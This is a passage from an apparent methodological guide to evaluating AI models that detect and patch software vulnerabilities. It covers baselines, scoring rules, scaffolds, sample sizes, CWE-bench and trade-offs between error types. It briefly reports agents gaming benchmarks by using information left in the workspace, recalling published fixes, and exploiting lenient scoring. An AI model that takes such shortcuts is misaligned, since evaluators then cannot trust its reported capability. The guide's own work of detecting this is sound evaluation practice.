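A benchmark should include the fixed version of every vulnerable program to catch models that flag everything. It should also include rewritten versions of some programs to catch models that depend on a particular wording. Each added version requires another run. Evaluators also need to check that each rewrite still has the flaw, preferably by running a proof-of-concept exploit. A "fixed" program may contain other flaws that a good model will report.

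### Decide how to score before the test

An evaluation should report the flag rate and, next to every score, the score of a detector that ignores the code and flags functions at the same rate. This takes almost no extra work. Without that baseline, GPT-5.2's first place by F1 in Cichoń and Dmitruk's tests looks like skill, even though flagging every function would have produced the same score.

Evaluators also need a written rule for partial credit. The *Security Benchmark* from Appen, a supplier of AI training data, groups related CWE numbers into families for scoring because the right number is often debatable. But scoring can also be too lenient. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a generated patch can stop a crash without repairing the flaw, and that benchmark scores often don't reflect the difference.

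Testers should keep the raw answers so that anyone who disagrees with the scoring rule, as some readers will, can rescore them without paying to run the models again. Berriche and colleagues recommend this, along with publishing the exact prompt, the scoring program and the share of unreadable answers. They audited eight benchmarks and could not reproduce 44 of 72 settings from the documentation alone.

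Findings that a benchmark doesn't list need review before they count as false alarms. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on the same three open-source projects. The models made 446 reports. Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and problems that an attacker could not reach, which left 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

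If the 121 issues are real, an answer key based on any one model would miss a large share of them. The small overlap also suggests that many more flaws remain. Ecologists' usual formula for estimating the number of species from how many they have seen only once or twice (Chao2) gives a minimum of about 290 flaws here. That figure is probably too high, because false reports also tend to come from only one model, and Echo calls its findings potential issues.

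Reviewing every unlisted finding is slow, so an evaluation can instead review a random sample and report precision as a range. The low end is the precision if all the unreviewed findings are false, and the high end is the precision if they are true at the same rate as the sampled ones.

### Give the model a fair chance, then read what it did

Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 tasks in the Claude Code scaffold, and 19% of its solutions passed the security tests. A week later, *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reported 29% for the same model on the same tasks in Cursor, another scaffold. Each score reflects the scaffold as well as the model. Testers should therefore report the scaffold, the exact model version, the tools, the number of attempts and the token limit. They should also keep raising the token limit until the score levels off or the money runs out.

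Suppose one scaffold suits Claude and another suits GPT. Testing each model in its better scaffold shows roughly what each can do. Testing both in the same scaffold makes the comparison simpler but may favour one of them. If the budget allows, testers should run each model in both scaffolds.

Finally, somebody has to read the transcripts, including those of failed attempts. When Endor Labs inspected solved tasks one by one, it found agents using information left in the workspace by mistake and fixes that the model had apparently recalled. It also found that the scoring could wrongly pass or fail a solution. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes revising the benchmark because agents could take shortcuts or succeed by legitimate routes that the old scoring did not recognise.

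Reviewing a modest random sample of passes can rule out widespread cheating. If reviewers read 60 and find no shortcuts, probably fewer than 5% of all passes used one, assuming the reviewers would recognise a shortcut. Blocking web access also prevents some cheating, but real attackers can use the web, so a test without it may underestimate the danger.

### A design with 1,000 pairs

Suppose some testers want to know how well an agent can judge a function when it has the whole repository. An invented test for this might work as follows:

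1. Collect 1,000 pairs from flaws disclosed after the models' training cutoffs, with no more than ten pairs from any project.
2. Have an agent try to trigger each flaw in the old version and confirm that the fixed version resists the same input. Two experts review the flaws that cause no crash and the cases that the agent could not settle.
3. Draw 100 pairs at random, have different experts check them again, and publish the error rate.
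4. In each run, give the model one version of the repository, without its later history, and name the function. The model must give a verdict and, if it reports a flaw, the cause.
5. Allow up to $10 per run. With 2,000 runs, each model costs up to $20,000.

Here are one invented model's verdicts:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Pair-correct | 200 |
| Both versions flagged | 450 |
| Both versions cleared | 300 |
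| Reversed | 50 |

The model gets 20% of the pairs right and flags 57.5% of the functions. A detector that flagged functions at random at the same rate would get 24.4% of the pairs right, but it would also get 24.4% backwards, flagging only the fixed version, for a net score of zero. The model's net score is 15 points, give or take 3, so its answers do depend on whether the code has been fixed, although it flags far too many functions. The testers would also count how many of the 200 correct pairs include the true cause of the vulnerability.

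A test with more pairs measures the pair-correct rate more precisely. With *n* pairs and a measured rate *p*, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) on either side of *p*. For a rate of 20%, that is about 5.5 percentage points with 200 pairs and 2.5 with 1,000, so the interval for the larger test runs from 17.5% to 22.5%.

This assumes that the pairs are independent. Pairs from one project often resemble each other, so a model that gets one right will tend to get others right too. With ten pairs from each of 100 projects and a correlation of 0.1 within projects, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, and the interval widens from 2.5 to 3.4 points. Adding projects therefore narrows the interval more than adding the same number of pairs from existing projects.

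**How many pairs does a comparison need?** Suppose a second model's true rate is 25%, five points higher than the first one's. If the testers give each model different pairs, they need about this many per model:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real one (its "power"). With 200 pairs each, the testers would usually miss the gap.

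Evaluators can reduce the number of pairs they need by giving both models the same ones. Only pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong then help to separate the models. If these make up a share *d* of the test, the number of pairs needed is roughly (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d* ÷ 0.05². When the two models' results are unrelated, *d* is 0.35 and the test still needs about 1,100 pairs. If the models mostly succeed on the same pairs, *d* might be 0.19, and about 600 are enough.

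Larger samples don't fix wrong labels. If 4% of the pairs are mislabelled, a perfect detector scores about 96%, however many pairs there are.

The testers could also rewrite the programs in 200 of the pairs. That many would be enough to detect a 12-point drop, the average effect of natural rewrites in the CyberGym experiment, but not a drop of two or three points.

A buyer still can't learn much from this design about false alarms in ordinary code, because it uses selected functions, half of which are vulnerable. To measure those false alarms, the testers would need to run the agent on whole programs and review everything it reports.

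### CWE-bench v2

CWE-bench, a recent benchmark, follows several of these rules. Collinear AI (2026) launched it in September with 100 tasks covering 54 types of weakness. On November 3, Gonzalez (2026) announced a second version on the Hugging Face blog in *CWE-bench v2*, subtitled "More coverage, quality, and transparency". The second version is presumably the edition described earlier, with 250 tasks and 185 CWEs.

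The agent has to find the flaw without help before repairing it, so the benchmark tests searching as well as judgement. The first version used held-out tasks, which developers could not train on, and its results included the cost of each run.

Collinear AI also altered the code, putting known kinds of vulnerability into well-known open-source programs so that an agent could not succeed just by remembering the published fix. In one task, an application had to revoke access tokens, which work like temporary passwords. Three of four leading agents repaired the routes described in the public record but missed a new one that the testers had added, so they got no credit. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on that version, 47% at the first attempt.

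CWE-bench does less well on the rules about false alarms. Its score counts successful repairs, so it gives no flag rate, and a buyer can't use it to predict how many worthless reports a tool would produce. The first version had 100 tasks, 18 of which no model solved. Those tasks may just be hard, but some may be faulty, and finding out would require an independent check of the answer key.

Collinear AI also sells training environments and evaluations to model developers, so a low score for every model is good for its business. That is a good reason for someone else to audit the results, though it doesn't suggest they are wrong.

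### Where the rules conflict

**Private tests and reproducibility.** Developers can train on a task once testers publish it, but outsiders can't look for wrong labels if testers keep it secret. Most of the errors in BigVul and CyberGym came to light because other researchers could examine the data. Testers can compromise by publishing part of the test. The software platform Replit released eight of the 17 products in *ViBench 2.0*, a benchmark for building web applications, and held back the other nine (Catasta, 2026).

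If testers divide the tasks at random into public and private parts, they can also check whether a model has seen the public part in training, because a model that has will probably do much better on it than on the private part. This check isn't very sensitive. With 1,000 pairs divided equally and a pair-correct rate around 20%, the gap would have to be about seven percentage points for an 80% chance of detection. Testers can let an independent auditor see the private part, and can publish it when they retire it.

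**Realism and control.** Artificial programs have reliable labels but are simpler than real programs, whose labels are uncertain. Planting flaws in real programs, as CWE-bench does, gives testers some realism and some reliability in the labels. However, a planted flaw may look out of place and be easier to spot than one a programmer made by accident. A fair check would mix planted and natural flaws and compare success rates on similar types of flaw.

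**Strict and lenient credit.** In ViBench 2.0, the strongest models passed up to 98% of individual test plans, but no model delivered a fully working product in more than 65% of its builds. Both figures are accurate, since the first counts passed plans and the second counts builds that work completely. The benchmark has 32 plans per product on average, so a model that passed each one independently 98% of the time would get everything right in only about half of its builds.

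Strict scoring usually makes sense for repairs, because an attacker needs only one route that the programmer missed. It makes less sense for detection, because a report that names the right function but the wrong line can still save an engineer most of the work. Testers should therefore publish both strict and lenient scores, and choose the main one before they see the results.

### Which error to fear

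An evaluator who asks whether a model is dangerous should worry most about a score that is too low. If the developer releases the model because of that score, attackers may use it to find flaws in software that millions of people use. Such a release is hard to reverse, and impossible to reverse if anyone can download the model's weights. A score that is too high may keep a useful tool from defenders, but further testing can correct it.

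For a company buying a detector, the main danger is a score that is too high, because the company then pays for a tool that gives its engineers too many false alarms. Curl's maintainers decided that more than half of the published reports VulnCheck counted from Anthropic's scanner were not vulnerabilities, and each one took somebody's time. If the score is too low, the company may pass over a good product, but it can usually discover the mistake with a cheap trial on its own code.

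Like *RealVuln*, Appen treats missed flaws as worse than false alarms and therefore puts recall first. A buyer should still err toward underestimating a tool's recall, because a company that overestimates it will stop looking for the flaws the tool missed. Appen's comparison also holds only if engineers keep reading the alarms.

The two users therefore need different tests of the same model:

| Choice | Judging danger | Buying a detector |
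|---|---|---|
| Budget | What a determined attacker could spend | What the company will pay for each scan |
| Repeated attempts | One success is enough if the attacker can check it | Every false alarm counts |
| Refusals | Remove or bypass them | Leave them in place |
| Code | Software that attackers would target | The company's own code |
| Real flaws missing from the key | Count them | Count those that the company would fix |
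| End of the uncertainty range to plan for | Upper | Lower |

In the 1,000-pair example, the range ran from 17.5% to 22.5%. If a developer had decided to add safeguards at 22%, the evaluator should recommend them, even though the measured score was 20%. A buyer who needed at least 18% should wait. A larger test would narrow the range and might keep both from being more cautious than necessary.

That range accounts only for chance in which pairs were included in the test. It doesn't account for a poor scaffold, a small budget or refusals, all of which can make a model look weaker than it would be if an attacker used it. An evaluator judging danger should therefore add a further margin, based on how much the score rose the last time somebody improved the scaffold or raised the budget.
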